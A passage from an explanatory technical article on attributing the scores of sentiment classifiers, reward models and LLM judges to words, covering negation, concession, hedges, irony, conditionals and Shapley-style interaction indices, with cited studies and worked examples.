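|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.5 | −2 |
| "good" | 2 | 0.5 |
| "not good" | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Shapley values of "not" and "good" | −2 and 0.5 | −2 and 0.5 |
| "never" | −1 | 1 |
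| "fails" | −1 | 1 |
| "never fails" | 2 | 2 |
| Shapley values of "never" and "fails" | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The judges give the phrase the same score and the same credits, and differ only on single-word inputs. The adding judge is contrived, since few classifiers would learn that "fails" is praise. A more realistic adding judge would score "never" and "fails" at −1 each and the phrase at −2, so the mistake would be visible in the phrase score.

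To test a real judge, an analyst needs four scores: one with neither word, one with each word alone, and one with both. If the judge simply adds the words' effects, the joint effect is zero. A non-zero joint effect rules out addition if the scores are logits, but not if they are probabilities.

A change of sign is stronger evidence. "Good" raises the composing judge's score by 2 when "not" is masked and lowers it by 1 when "not" is present. An increasing function of an additive score cannot produce this change, because a word with a positive weight raises the sum, and therefore the output, in every context. The test misses negation that weakens a word without reversing it. If "not good" scored 0, "good" would still add 0.5 after "not", although the joint effect would be −1.5.

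Four ordinary sentences avoid the gaps that masking leaves:

- The film impresses.
- The film never impresses.
- The film fails to impress.
- The film never fails to impress.

An English speaker reads the first and last sentences as praise and the middle two as criticism. Suppose a judge scores the first three sentences 2, −2 and −1.5. If "never" and "fails to" have fixed effects of −4 and −3.5, the last sentence must score 2 − 4 − 3.5 = −5.5, the lowest of the four. The judge gets the first three right, so testing it only on single negations of praise would not reveal this error. A test set for negation therefore needs double negatives, or negated criticism such as "not bad".

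### What happens inside language models

Large language models are more likely to use composition than the small networks above. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for composition in six large language models and contrasted negation with factual recall, which earlier research had explained as addition. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", the words "Colosseum" and "country" each independently make "Italy" more likely. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", the word "not" does not by itself make any particular answer more likely, because it can go in front of any concept.

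Zhou and colleagues wrote 81 question pairs by hand, used GPT-4 to expand them to 162, and put each into four templates, for 648 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair contains a negation and the other does not. Each has its own correct answer, such as "frog" for an animal that is an amphibian and "dog" for one that is not. They tested base models, which continue text and are not trained to follow instructions, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families, each with roughly 7 billion parameters. A model passed a prompt if it gave the correct answer a higher logit than the other prompt's answer, so guessing would score 50%.

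On affirmative prompts, accuracy ranged from 91.8% to 96.5%. On negated prompts it ranged from 45.2% to 57.6%, which looks as if the models ignored "not". To check, Zhou and colleagues measured sensitivity, the share of pairs in which

$$\ell_{\text{neg}}(y_-)-\ell_{\text{neg}}(y_+)\;>\;\ell_{\text{aff}}(y_-)-\ell_{\text{aff}}(y_+)$$

Here ℓ is a logit under the negated or the affirmative prompt, y₋ is the correct answer to the negated prompt ("dog") and y₊ is the correct answer to the affirmative one ("frog"). Sensitivity was between 95.1% and 97.8%, so adding "not" almost always moved the models towards the right answer, but often not far enough. If "frog" leads "dog" by 4 without "not" and by 1 with it, the model is sensitive to the negation but still answers wrongly.

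High sensitivity is also evidence against simple addition. "Not" should shift the answer away from frogs in one prompt and away from birds in another, so a fixed contribution from the word is unlikely to be in the right direction so often. In 500 trials per model, randomly chosen pairs of answers never produced a comparable average shift.

Zhou and colleagues trace many of the wrong answers to attention heads, the components that move information between words, in the later layers. These heads pick up associations such as "amphibian" with "frog" and promote the affirmative answer regardless of "not". When the researchers restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards to the first and current tokens, accuracy on negated prompts rose to between 64.2% and 68.7% with the best layer for each model. Across saved training stages of OLMo 2, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training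 before it recovered, which suggests that the bias is learned.

The heads that handle negation could work in two ways. A model could promote animals in general and then suppress amphibians, or it could construct a representation of "not an amphibian" and promote words that fit it. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B do both, but construction is more prominent. In Llama, early layers copy information about "not" to the position of the negated word, where a linear classifier could detect it almost perfectly by layer 4. Attention around layer 14 then carries a combined representation to the end of the prompt. When the researchers translated this output into vocabulary, they found "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". A language model labelled the results, and in over 80% of examples it found words related to the negated phrase among the ten most promoted in at least one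 layer. Over 30% of examples showed evidence of suppression.

The experiment covers only explicit markers such as "not" and leaves out words like "seldom" and "unhappy". It also tests how models complete a sentence, which is a different task from grading a text.

Newer and larger models still often mishandle negation. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, built a set of 105,048 examples by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into existing questions. They asked eight models both versions, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Models that answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and about 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Some of these errors may be due to the unusual questions. Few people would ask what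 is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake.

Repetition was more common when the model was more confident in its original answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the share of one attention head's attention that went to the words identifying the original answer, such as "Spain", fell from 36% to 9% when the question contained a negation. In failed cases, it fell from 38% to 17%. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that the mechanism for negation is present but too weak.

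The two papers differ on what the models promote instead. Yoon and colleagues found a stock alternative for each category, such as "Paris" for capitals, that depends little on the excluded answer. Zhou and colleagues found representations built from the negated phrase. The different questions may explain part of this, since "not gas" leaves two common options while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands. Sentiment is probably closer to "not gas", because "good" has an obvious opposite, but neither paper tested it.

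A judge that applies negation weakly would fall somewhere between adding and composing. Suppose such a judge gives "not good" a score of 0.5 and leaves the single-word scores unchanged. The joint effect is −1, which has the right sign, and the Shapley values are 1.5 for "good" and −1 for "not". An interaction score would show that the judge responds to "not", even though its verdict would still be wrong.

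### Judges tested on negated text

Reward models, at least, do not attach a fixed value to each word. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had reward models score single tokens as answers to prompts about the "best", "greatest" or "worst" thing. Tokens with more positive sentiment tended to score higher under "best" and "greatest" and lower under "worst". A judge that adds fixed word values could not produce this change of sign. In this test, however, the prompt reverses the value of the response, and it does so without the word "not".

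Hate speech classifiers have more trouble with negation. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three language models on HateCheck, a set of short texts that isolate particular difficulties. Of the texts that are harmless because they negate a hateful statement, Llama 3 misjudged 37% and Flan-T5 misjudged 22%, as one would expect if hateful words kept much of their weight under negation. But Llama 3 also misjudged 94% of texts that quote hate speech to condemn it, so negation is only part of a wider problem with hateful words in harmless texts.

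In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), Elkins and Chun gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas in the forms "They should do this" and "They should not do this". They counted agreement with the first form and disagreement with the second as endorsement of the action. Four small models endorsed the action 24% of the time in the affirmative form and 77% in the negated form. That means these models agreed with 24% of the affirmative statements and 23% of the negated ones, so on average "not" made almost no difference to their answers.

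Disagreeing with both statements can be consistent if an action is permissible but not required. Elkins and Chun found this explanation in only 1 of 198 hand-labelled responses. They also found that the agree-or-disagree format overstates endorsement by 38%, so the true swing is probably smaller. Most commercial models were more stable, and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57% less sensitive to the framing than the non-reasoning version.

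A direct check is to ask a judge the same question in affirmative and negated form and see whether the answer flips. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that judge whether an image matches a description, asking, for instance, whether a bench is wooden and whether it is non-wooden. A judge that handled the negation correctly would change its answer every time, but Qwen3-VL-32B did so for 77.5% of the items and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for 40.7%. When a requirement was negated, all eight judges agreed less with human labels if the question was negated too.

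The same study included three reward models and three similarity measures that give an image and its description a single score. The rank correlation between these scores and human ratings was between 0.21 and 0.49 for descriptions with one positive requirement, and between −0.22 and 0.21 for descriptions with one negated requirement. Each correlation is imprecise because it rests on only 70 to 90 images, but all six methods had a lower correlation for negated requirements. People also found negation harder, with all three annotators agreeing on 88% of the affirmative statements and 70% of the negated ones.

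A judge can also mishandle negation after understanding the text. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes an LLM judge which correctly explained that a response failed a negated criterion, but then recorded the criterion as met. Dividing that verdict among the words of the response would give the credits the wrong sign.

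## Concession, irony and conditionals

Negation usually has a visible marker such as "not". Concession, irony and conditionals can change a verdict just as much, but they affect whole clauses, and irony often has no marker. The scores in the games below are invented, and pure filler again scores 0.

### Concession

A writer who makes a concession admits a point and then rejects the conclusion that would normally follow from it. "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" admits a flaw that would usually lead to a bad review, and "but" marks the turn towards praise. Suppose an analyst treats the two clauses and "but" as three parts:

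| Parts kept | Score |
|---|---|
| plot clause | −2 |
| "but" | 0 |
| acting clause | 2 |
| plot clause and "but" | −2 |
| "but" and acting clause | 2 |
| both clauses without "but" | 0 |
| all three | 1.5 |

Each pair's score is the sum of its members' separate effects, so all the pairwise joint effects are zero. The three separate effects add up to 0, but the whole sentence scores 1.5, so the three-way Möbius coefficient is 1.5. The Shapley value gives each part a third of this coefficient, which makes the credits −1.5 for the plot clause, 0.5 for "but" and 2.5 for the acting clause.

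In the finished sentence, the remark about the plot lowers the score by only 0.5, from 2 to 1.5. Its credit is −1.5 because in two thirds of the orders the plot clause is added before "but", the acting clause or both, when it is still a plain complaint that lowers the score by 2.

Some judges may even prefer a review that admits a flaw, because it is more informative or more credible than pure praise. Suppose the full sentence scores 3 and the other scores stay the same. Deleting the plot clause lowers the score from 3 to 2, so the clause helps, yet its credit is −2 + 1 = −1. If the full sentence scores w, the credit is −2 + w/3. The clause helps whenever w is above 2, but its credit stays negative until w reaches 6. In between, an editor who cut the clause because of its negative credit would lower the score.

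Reversing the clauses usually reverses the emphasis. If "The acting is superb, but the plot is thin" scores −1.5, the credit for "but" changes from 0.5 to −0.5, and the clauses get 1.5 and −2.5. The way the analyst cuts the text matters too. Joining "but" to the acting clause in the original sentence leaves two parts with a pairwise joint effect of 1.5, so a search limited to pairs would find the concession in this version and miss it in the three-part one. (Interaction indices also give different numbers for the three-part game, depending on the index.)

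Older sentiment models had trouble with sentences of the form "X but Y" whose halves differed in sentiment. Yin and colleagues tested models on such sentences and counted a case as correct only if the model labelled X, Y and the whole sentence correctly. SentiBERT passed 30.7% of cases, and BERT with averaged word vectors passed 26.1%. A model that got each label right two thirds of the time, with independent errors, would also pass about 30%, so the low scores do not show that "but" caused the errors.

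In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) used invented words to isolate the effect of the connective. From "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", a reader can infer that wugs are leafy vegetables. "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" supports the same inference, because "although" signals that the preference goes against the speaker's general taste. The researchers asked 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters yes-or-no questions about such sentences. Thirteen of the models scored at least five percentage points above chance on causal connectives such as "because", but all 17 were at chance on concessive ones such as "although".

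Results were especially poor when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence, and some fell below chance. A model that read "although" as "because" would get all of these questions wrong, so the below-chance results are consistent with models partly confusing the two. A model tuned for step-by-step reasoning did best on the other connectives but no better than the others on concession. How often a connective appears in web text did not explain the results. Accuracy rose when Brubaker and colleagues replaced the invented words with real ones, so that world knowledge supported the answer, but it rose least for concession. These results concern inference in fairly small models. A judge that cannot draw these inferences could still learn from examples that praise after "but" tends to decide a review.

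A judge of a mixed review also has to weigh the strength against the weakness. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, compared how 21 LLM judges do this for pairs of responses to the same prompt. Each judge chose the better response overall and compared the two on 87 attributes, such as clarity and correctness. When two judges preferred different responses, they still agreed on which one had more of a given attribute 85.9% of the time (excluding two judges that strongly favoured one position). The judges differed more in how much weight they gave each attribute, and those weights were stable when the researchers estimated them from separate halves of the data. Two judges might therefore both notice the thin plot and the superb acting but disagree about the film overall.

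A weighted sum of attribute comparisons predicted about 82% of the judges' overall choices. This is good evidence that addition is a useful model at the level of attributes, but little evidence that it is useful at the level of words, because a judge has to read "but" and both clauses before it can compare the responses on an attribute like balance or insight. Cao and colleagues also note that the weights describe a judge's behaviour, not its internal computation.

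None of these three studies divides a score among the parts of a concessive sentence, although researchers have used mixed reviews to test contextual decomposition, a method that attributes a model's output to phrases.

### Hedges

"I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Paris" is a concession too, since the speaker admits doubt and answers anyway. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) set out how a reward model that knows the subject should rank such answers, from best to worst: direct and correct, hedged and correct, hedged and wrong, direct and wrong. Scores of 3, 2, −1 and −2 would fit this ranking. The hedge then lowers the score of a correct answer by 1 and raises that of a wrong answer by 1, so no single fixed value for the hedge can account for both changes.

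The five reward models they tested did not follow this ranking. All five scored direct wrong answers significantly higher than hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy in choosing correct answers over wrong ones also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained a hedge. Hedges thus tended to lower the score whether or not the answer was right, which is consistent with a fixed penalty. If the penalty is fixed, a negative credit for "I'm not entirely sure" would be accurate, and the problem would be judge error.

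A further experiment suggests that the models were not simply adding separate effects of the hedge and the answer. Fein and colleagues found the direction in each model's internal activations that separated hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. This generally raised the scores of hedged answers relative to direct ones, but not equally on every question. Each model now scored direct answers above hedged ones on questions where it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly, and below them where it had ranked the unhedged answers wrongly. The most likely explanation is that the models already combined the hedge and the answer in a sensible way, but a larger general penalty on hedging had masked this.

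LLM judges have shown a similar penalty. *EMBER*, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), adds phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers without changing whether they are correct. When Llama-3-8B graded correct answers from GPT-4 against a reference, hedges cut its accuracy from 95.0% to 47.8%. On incorrect answers, they raised it from 46.8% to 87.2%, but only because the judge had become more likely to reject any answer. For the larger Llama-3-70B, accuracy on the same correct answers fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges showed no such bias. Both Llama models are now old, and the effect was smaller in the larger one, so current judges may not share the problem.

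The effect of hedges also depends on a judge's training data. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained on pairs in which the preferred response was more polite and happened to contain 37% more hedges. The correlation between the model's preferences and the number of hedges rose from 0.07 to 0.26. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models favoured vague statements more than people did. A judge may therefore penalise an answer that admits doubt but reward one that is vague.

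*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, uses a formula that gives the exact joint effect of hedges on the reward. It multiplies the reward by e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905 for each hedge beyond a quota, which is one to three hedges for a typical description. Suppose a description has three hedges, a quota of two and a reward of 1 before the penalty. Its reward after the penalty is 0.905. If the quota stays fixed during masking, removing any one hedge raises the reward to 1, and removing the content lowers it to 0.

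The loss of 0.095 therefore comes from the content and the three hedges together. Each of these four parts gets a credit of about −0.024 for it, which leaves the content with 0.976. Yet deleting any single hedge restores the full 0.095, four times its negative credit, and deleting a second gains nothing more. A writer who relied on the credits would underestimate the gain from the first deletion and wrongly expect another from the second.

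### Irony within the text

In verbal irony, a speaker usually means something close to the opposite of the literal words. Bagga, Bernard and colleagues (2024), in *Was that Sarcasm?*, cite a theory that sarcasm is a kind of negation without an explicit marker, and use the example "I love being ignored". The next table compares it with a sincere complaint, treating "being ignored" as one part and leaving out "I":

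| | "I love being ignored" | "I hate being ignored" |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the verb alone | 2 | −2 |
| Score of "being ignored" alone | −1 | −1 |
| Score of both | −3 | −3 |
| Joint effect | −4 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the verb | 0 | −2 |
| Shapley value of "being ignored" | −3 | −1 |

The judge interprets both sentences correctly and scores each −3. In the sincere one, the verb receives most of the negative attribution. In the ironic one, "love" receives zero and "being ignored" receives the whole −3, even though deleting "love" would raise the score to −1. The attribution for "love" is zero because its effects of +2 and −2 cancel, as they did for "good" in the harsher version of "not good". This makes it look as if the judge had skipped the verb and reacted to a complaint.

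The result depends on how strongly the judge reads the irony, and people differ on this too. In *Interpreting Verbal Irony*, Ghosh, Musi and colleagues (2019) asked five people to rephrase each of 1,000 ironic tweets. One tweet called a politician a passionate, inspiring speaker. Some people rephrased this as "boring" or "dull", while another wrote only that he was not passionate or inspiring, which is milder. If a judge took the milder view of "I love being ignored" and scored it −1.5, "love" would get a credit of 0.75 and "being ignored" −2.25, so the explanation would show "love" as praise even though the sentence contains none.

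Sarcasm detectors score whether a text is sarcastic, not whether it is favourable. Neither "love" nor "being ignored" is sarcastic alone. If each scores 0 and the two together score 4, each gets a credit of 2, as if both were independent signs of sarcasm. *A Transformer and Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Contextual Sarcasm Detection* (2025) notes that word-level explanations can give similar weights to different words when sarcasm works through something like analogy. The equal split is one possible cause of these similar weights, even when the detector handles the sentence perfectly.

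Detectors can also rely on words that merely accompany irony. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish irony markers, such as interjections and emoticons, from irony factors, which cannot be removed without destroying the irony. "Driving in Detroit is fun ;)" stays ironic without the wink. If a detector relies on the wink, an attribution that gives the wink high credit correctly explains the detector's decision, but it doesn't explain why the sentence is ironic. Bagga and colleagues describe a large collection of Reddit comments in which "obviously" and "clearly" were among the phrases that indicated sarcasm, so a detector that only added up such markers could do fairly well.

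### Irony that depends on context

"I love being ignored" states both of the ideas that clash. Researchers call this explicit incongruity, but they distinguish it from implicit incongruity in two ways. The definition that Bagga and colleagues use requires explicit incongruity to have words of opposite sentiment. A remark by someone who claims to "adore" a paper and to have turned it into a doggy bag is therefore implicit, because the doggy bag only implies a low opinion. Ghosh and colleagues call incongruity implicit when one of the clashing ideas is missing from the message and the reader has to supply it, as in "You are such a nice friend!!!".

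Their definition is more useful for attribution. The doggy bag is in the text, so an analyst can mask it and measure its joint effect with "adore". In the nice friend example there is nothing to mask, because the cue is whatever the friend did, which the text doesn't state. Ghosh and colleagues classified 61.3% of their ironic tweets as implicit and 38.7% as explicit. The share of tweets whose words contain both halves of the clash is probably below 38.7%, because they also counted a tweet as explicit when an attached picture supplied the clash.

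Suppose a customer writes "The waiter forgot us for an hour" and a friend replies "Great service!" The reply scores 2 by itself, the first message scores −2, and the two together score −4. If each message is treated as one part, their joint effect is −4, and the credits are 0 for the reply and −4 for the first message. An analyst who wants to explain the judgment of the reply might instead keep the first message in every masked version. The score then goes from −2 to −4, so the credits for the reply's words add up to −2. Without the first message, they would add up to +2.

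Both sets of credits are correct for their context, but dividing −2 between "great" and "service" cannot show that the waiter is the reason for the negative sign. If the judge saw the first message as text, an analyst can fix this by treating that message as another part. When the judge supplies the context from its own knowledge, masking can only partly explain the judgment. Masking "Detroit" in the tweet about driving would show that the word matters, but not what the judge knows about driving there.

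Context can greatly improve accuracy. Bagga and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model that saw only a tweet's text detected sarcasm with 75.4% accuracy. Adding information about the author, such as the topics and sentiment of earlier tweets, raised this to 84.9%, and including the audience and conversation as well raised it only to 85.1%. Some of the gain may come from a shortcut, since they also report that a model learned to tell sarcastic characters from sincere ones on a dataset of television dialogue. Attributing a judgment to the words alone would hide the effects of both the legitimate context and the shortcut.

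*Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025) applies attribution to sarcasm judgments. The researchers trained Llama-2-13B to classify replies in political Reddit threads and reached 83.5% accuracy, slightly above the human level. They then computed SHAP values for some of the model's correct and incorrect decisions, and one person interpreted them. They also tried integrated gradients, which mostly credited uninformative tokens such as line breaks.

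In one case, the post was "Morgan Freeman endorses Clinton" and the sarcastic reply was "I'm officially an atheist now". The model classified the reply as sincere. According to SHAP, the mention of the actor pushed the prediction towards "sarcastic", while the mention of atheism pushed it towards "sincere". The joke probably depends on Freeman's role as God in the film *Bruce Almighty*, and the researchers suggest that the model either lacked this information or failed to use it.

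The credits cannot separate those two explanations, because the film is in neither message. They also don't show whether the model connected the actor with atheism. Scores with each phrase masked, and with both masked, would reveal any joint effect between them. Even a large joint effect would not show what the connection was, so the analyst might also replace Freeman with an actor who never played God and see whether the verdict changes.

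### How well judges detect sarcasm

Recent tests suggest that judges still miss a fair amount of sarcasm, though most of the models tested are no longer the latest. In *CFMS* (2026), a benchmark that combines text with images, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged whether an item was sarcastic 72% to 79% of the time. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online arguments about AI, an automatic detector missed 24 of 112 posts that people had labelled toxic. Ten of those 24 used sarcasm or mild derision. The study doesn't report how many sarcastic posts the detector caught, so the detector's miss rate for sarcasm is unknown.

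A judge's confidence is a weak signal of sarcasm. Shroff (2026), in *When AI Rewrites, Classifiers Relax*, ran a sentiment classifier on 3,468 tweets and found an average confidence of 0.741 on sarcastic ones and 0.770 on the rest. The difference is statistically clear but far too small to identify individual sarcastic tweets. The dataset has no sentiment labels, so the study could not measure how often the classifier took sarcastic praise literally. In the earlier game, a judge that took "I love being ignored" literally might score it 2 − 1 = 1. The additive credits of 2 and −1 would then correctly describe how it reached the wrong verdict.

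### Conditionals

A conditional limits a statement to certain circumstances. In "Take two tablets, but only if your doctor has ruled out kidney disease", the condition can turn dangerous advice into sound advice. The table shows how a judge of medical answers might score it, along with a judge of product reviews for "If the battery lasted, this would be a great phone":

| | Tablets | Phone |
|---|---|---|
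| Score of the main clause alone | −2 | 1.5 |
| Score of the condition alone | 0 | −0.5 |
| Score of both | 2 | −1 |
| Joint effect | 4 | −2 |
| Shapley value of the main clause | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the condition | 2 | −1.5 |

In the tablets example, the condition gets all the credit and the advice gets none, although neither is useful alone. The condition has nothing to apply to without the advice, and the advice could harm someone with kidney disease if the condition is left out.

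A neutral instruction followed by a separate, useful remark worth 2 would have the same credits, but deleting that remark would only lower the score from 2 to 0. Deleting the condition lowers it from 2 to −2, because the remaining advice is unsafe. The credits therefore reflect only half the harm of losing the condition, which matters if someone uses them to shorten medical answers.

A judge also has to work out which parts of a sentence a condition applies to. In "Take two tablets and drink plenty of water, but only if your doctor has ruled out kidney disease", the condition could apply to the tablets alone or to the water as well. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) describes a test in which people and language models rate how likely it is that something a conditional takes for granted is true. An LLM judge then checks the models' reasoning against a list of criteria,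 including whether the model identified the scope of the condition correctly.

The sentence about the phone is a counterfactual. It implies that the battery does not last and that the phone is therefore not great, without stating either. Its main clause still gets a credit of 0.5, so the explanation lists "this would be a great phone" as a point in the phone's favour. A manufacturer collecting phrases with positive credit from reviews would count this one as praise.

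Small changes in grammar can change the verdict. "If the battery lasts, this will be a great phone" sounds hopeful and leaves the matter open, while "If the battery lasted, this would be a great phone" implies that the battery doesn't last. A judge could score the second sentence lower by giving "would" a negative weight, without any composition. An analyst can test for this by adding a counterfactual about a fault, such as "If the battery died early, this would be a terrible phone". This implies that the battery is fine, so it should score higher than a plain statement that the battery dies early and the phone is terrible. A fixed negative weight for "would" would lower its score instead.

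Little evidence is available on how LLM judges handle conditionals. *Quantifying LLM Biases Across Instruction Boundary in Mixed Question Forms* (2025) gives examples of an LLM judge deciding whether a reply treated a statement as proved, disproved or unknown. One reply said the statement "holds merit" if we consider the primary evidence, but that other interpretations exist. The judge correctly chose "unknown". It also correctly judged a concessive reply that called the first assessment favourable but doubted the assumptions behind it. Both cases are easy, because a judge could get them right by reacting to the expressions of doubt without working out which claims depended on which.

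Neither these two studies of conditionals nor the hedge studies above attribute a score to the words, so the direct attribution evidence in this section comes from sarcasm and mixed reviews. Measuring attribution for a short conditional takes little computation, because the four-score test for negation also works with the condition and the main clause as the two parts.

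## Interaction indices and what each one measures

An interaction index assigns numbers to groups of parts as well as to single parts, so "never fails" can have its own number. Several indices are in use, and they can assign different numbers to the same pair of words, sometimes with different signs. Most of them average the same measurement in different ways.

### The discrete derivative

The joint effect of two parts, as defined earlier, is measured against pure filler. Two parts may interact differently once other parts are present. The discrete derivative makes the same comparison in any context T, where T is a set of parts that includes neither i nor j:

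$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

The interaction between i and j is the effect of adding j when i is present, minus the effect of adding j when i is absent. Swapping i and j gives the same number.

The concession game for "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" has three parts: the plot clause, "but" and the acting clause. The derivative of the two clauses is 0 + 2 − 2 + 0 = 0 without "but" and 1.5 + 2 − 2 + 0 = 1.5 with it, so the clauses interact only when "but" connects them.

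The derivative of three parts is the change in a pair's derivative when the third part is added, which is 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 here. Repeating this step gives the derivative of any group S:

$$\Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L)=\sum_{L\subseteq T}m(S\cup L)$$

If T is empty, the result is the Möbius coefficient m(S). Every part added to the context can bring in further coefficients.

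Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal point out in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices* that a triple with a derivative of zero can still contain interacting parts. For example, in a review that calls the plot "not good" and then praises the music, "not" and "good" interact strongly. If the remark about the music leaves that interaction unchanged, the derivative for "not", "good" and the remark together is zero.

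### What the sign means

A positive derivative means that two parts together score higher than their separate effects would predict, and a negative one means they score lower. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) gives a common interpretation from research on decisions with several criteria. Positive interaction resembles taking the minimum of two scores, so both criteria must be met, while negative interaction resembles taking the maximum, so either is enough.

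That interpretation works when both parts push the score up. Language has other cases, shown here with invented scores and filler at 0:

| Words | First alone | Second alone | Both | Derivative | Effect of second word after first | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blown", "away" | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | both needed |
| "superb", "excellent" | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | redundancy |
| "dull", "boring" | −2 | −2 | −2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | redundancy |
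| "not", "good" | −0.5 | 2 | −1.5 | −3 | −1 | reversal |
| "never", "fails" | −1 | −1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | reversal |

A negative derivative can therefore mean that two words of praise repeat each other or that one word reverses the other. A positive derivative is just as ambiguous. To tell the cases apart, an analyst must compare the second word's effect with and without the first. "Excellent" adds 2 alone and 0.5 after "superb", so its effect shrinks but keeps its sign. The effect of "good" changes sign after "not". The second word's effect after the first equals its effect alone plus the derivative, so it reverses only when the derivative has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude than the effect alone.

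Positive interactions from redundancy also occur outside language. Dhamdhere and colleagues trained a model to predict house prices and found that most influential feature pairs were substitutes. When a house's predicted price was below average, the features' separate effects were negative and their pairwise interactions were positive. The researchers suggest that correlated features were the cause.

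### The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices

A pair has a separate derivative for every context, and an index has to reduce them to one number. The Shapley interaction index uses this average:

$$I_{\mathrm{Sh}}(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|S|-|T|)!}{(n-|S|+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T)$$

Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, explain the weights as a random draw. First draw the size of the context, with every size equally likely, and then draw a context of that size. For a single part, the result is the ordinary Shapley value. The Banzhaf interaction index makes every context equally likely instead:

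$$I_{\mathrm{Bz}}(S)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-|S|}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\Delta_S v(T)$$

For a single part, this gives the Banzhaf value, a plain average of the part's marginal contributions over all sets of other parts.

Fujimoto and colleagues trace the pairwise Shapley version to the game theorist Guillermo Owen. Toshiaki Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered it about twenty years later, and Michel Grabisch then extended it to larger groups. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, derived both indices from axioms. Linearity and symmetry extend the Shapley axioms of the same names to groups. The other two are:

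- *Dummy*: a part that adds the same amount in every context gets that amount as its credit and has no interactions.
- *Recursion*: a group's interaction is the interaction of the group without part j when j is always present, minus the same quantity when j is always absent.

The recursive axiom determines all the interactions once the credits of single parts are known. Requiring those credits to add up to the total score gives the Shapley interaction index. The Banzhaf index instead requires *2-efficiency*, which means that if two parts are merged into one, the merged part's credit must equal the sum of their credits.

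This matters when there is no obvious way to divide a text into parts. In the concession game, "but" has a Banzhaf value of 0.375 and the acting clause has 2.375. If the analyst joins them into one part, its Banzhaf value is 2.75, the sum of the two. Their separate Shapley values add up to 3, but the joined part's Shapley value is also 2.75.

Fujimoto and colleagues consider the recursive axiom technical and tailor-made, and propose a more intuitive condition to replace it. If "blown" and "away" have no effect in any context unless both are present, their interaction should equal the credit that "blown away" would get as a single part. The Shapley interaction index meets this condition with Shapley credits, and the Banzhaf index meets it with Banzhaf credits. The related chaining index agrees with the Shapley value for single parts but fails the condition. It gives each pair two thirds of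 a three-way effect, while the Shapley interaction index gives half.

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices measure how strongly the parts in a group interact on average. They do not divide the score among groups, and adding all their values together counts some effects more than once. For example, the Shapley values of single parts already add up to the whole score before any interactions are included.

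### Shapley-Taylor and n-Shapley values

For an explanation whose numbers sum to the total effect, the analyst must choose an order, which is the size of the largest group that gets a number. An order-two explanation gives numbers only to single parts and pairs, so those numbers must include any three-way effect.

The Shapley-Taylor index, from Dhamdhere and colleagues, puts all of it in the largest groups allowed. For order k,

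$$I_{\mathrm{ST}}(S)=\begin{cases}m(S) & \text{if } |S|<k\\[4pt]\dfrac{k}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\dfrac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{|T|}} & \text{if } |S|=k\end{cases}$$

At order two, the index for a single part is its separate effect. The index for a pair is the pair's derivative in the context of the parts added before both of its members, averaged over all orders of adding the parts.

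The Shapley-Taylor index satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and a broader form of efficiency, in which the values for single parts and groups add up to v(N) − v(∅). These four axioms do not determine a unique index above order one. Dhamdhere and colleagues therefore add the *interaction distribution* axiom, under which a pure joint effect contributes nothing to any smaller group of fewer than k parts. An effect of t parts, with t larger than k, is divided equally among its k-part subsets. The name comes from the Taylor series, which approximates a function with a limited number of terms and a remainder. The values below order k correspond to the ordinary terms, and those at order k to the remainder.

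Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, start from the Shapley interaction index and correct the smaller groups so that the total comes out right. They call the results n-Shapley values, where n is the order (written k here to avoid confusion with the number of parts):

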